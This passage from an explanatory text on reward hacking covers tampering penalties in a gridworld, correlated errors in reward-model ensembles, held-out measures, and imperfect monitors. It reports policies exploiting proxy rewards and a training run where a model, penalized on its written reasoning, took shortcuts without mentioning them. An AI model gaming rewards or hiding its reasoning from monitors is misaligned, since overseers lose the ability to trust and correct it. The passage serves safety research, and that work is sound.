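| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer had expected the task to remain unsolved in most runs at a penalty of 0.1. In a simplified version of the gridworld, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so a penalty of 0.01 may have been slightly too low. The study covers only two small gridworlds and essentially one configuration of PPO. A stronger or weaker incentive to explore might change the result.

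### Independent measures, held-out measures and costs on tampering

Several measures of the same harm protect against each other's errors only if those errors are independent. Two sensors that each miss 10% of breakages will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but the same 10% if they share a camera. Training can also push the policy towards situations that both sensors miss, so a test on ordinary shifts may overstate the protection.

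Groups of reward models have this weakness because, as Li and colleagues note, the models share systematic errors. In Liu and colleagues' language model task, the policy trained with a group of reward models had the highest proxy score of the three trained policies but the lowest true reward, at 16.12, compared with 16.32 for max-min and 16.51 for ORPO. The reference policy's true reward was 15.97.

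Another precaution is to keep some measures out of training, as with the hidden performance measure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks the correlation between the proxy and a separate true reward over a moving window. A correlation near 1 is healthy, and a fall towards zero or below suggests that the policy is exploiting the proxy. Correlation can miss a constant bias, though. A sensor that always recorded half of the breakages would correlate perfectly with the true count, so the designer should also compare the amounts.

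Held-out measures lose value if they affect training indirectly. For example, a designer who trains 100 robots and keeps the one with the best inspection report is selecting partly for errors in the inspection. Accidental penalties can do similar damage. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

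A direct penalty on tampering worked in DoorKey because the reset was a single known action and the designer could penalize every use. Outside a gridworld, the designer may not know every way of tampering, and the penalty depends on how tampering is measured. If a monitor detects only one use in ten, a penalty of 0.1 becomes an expected penalty of 0.01, which was too small to restore task performance in DoorKey.
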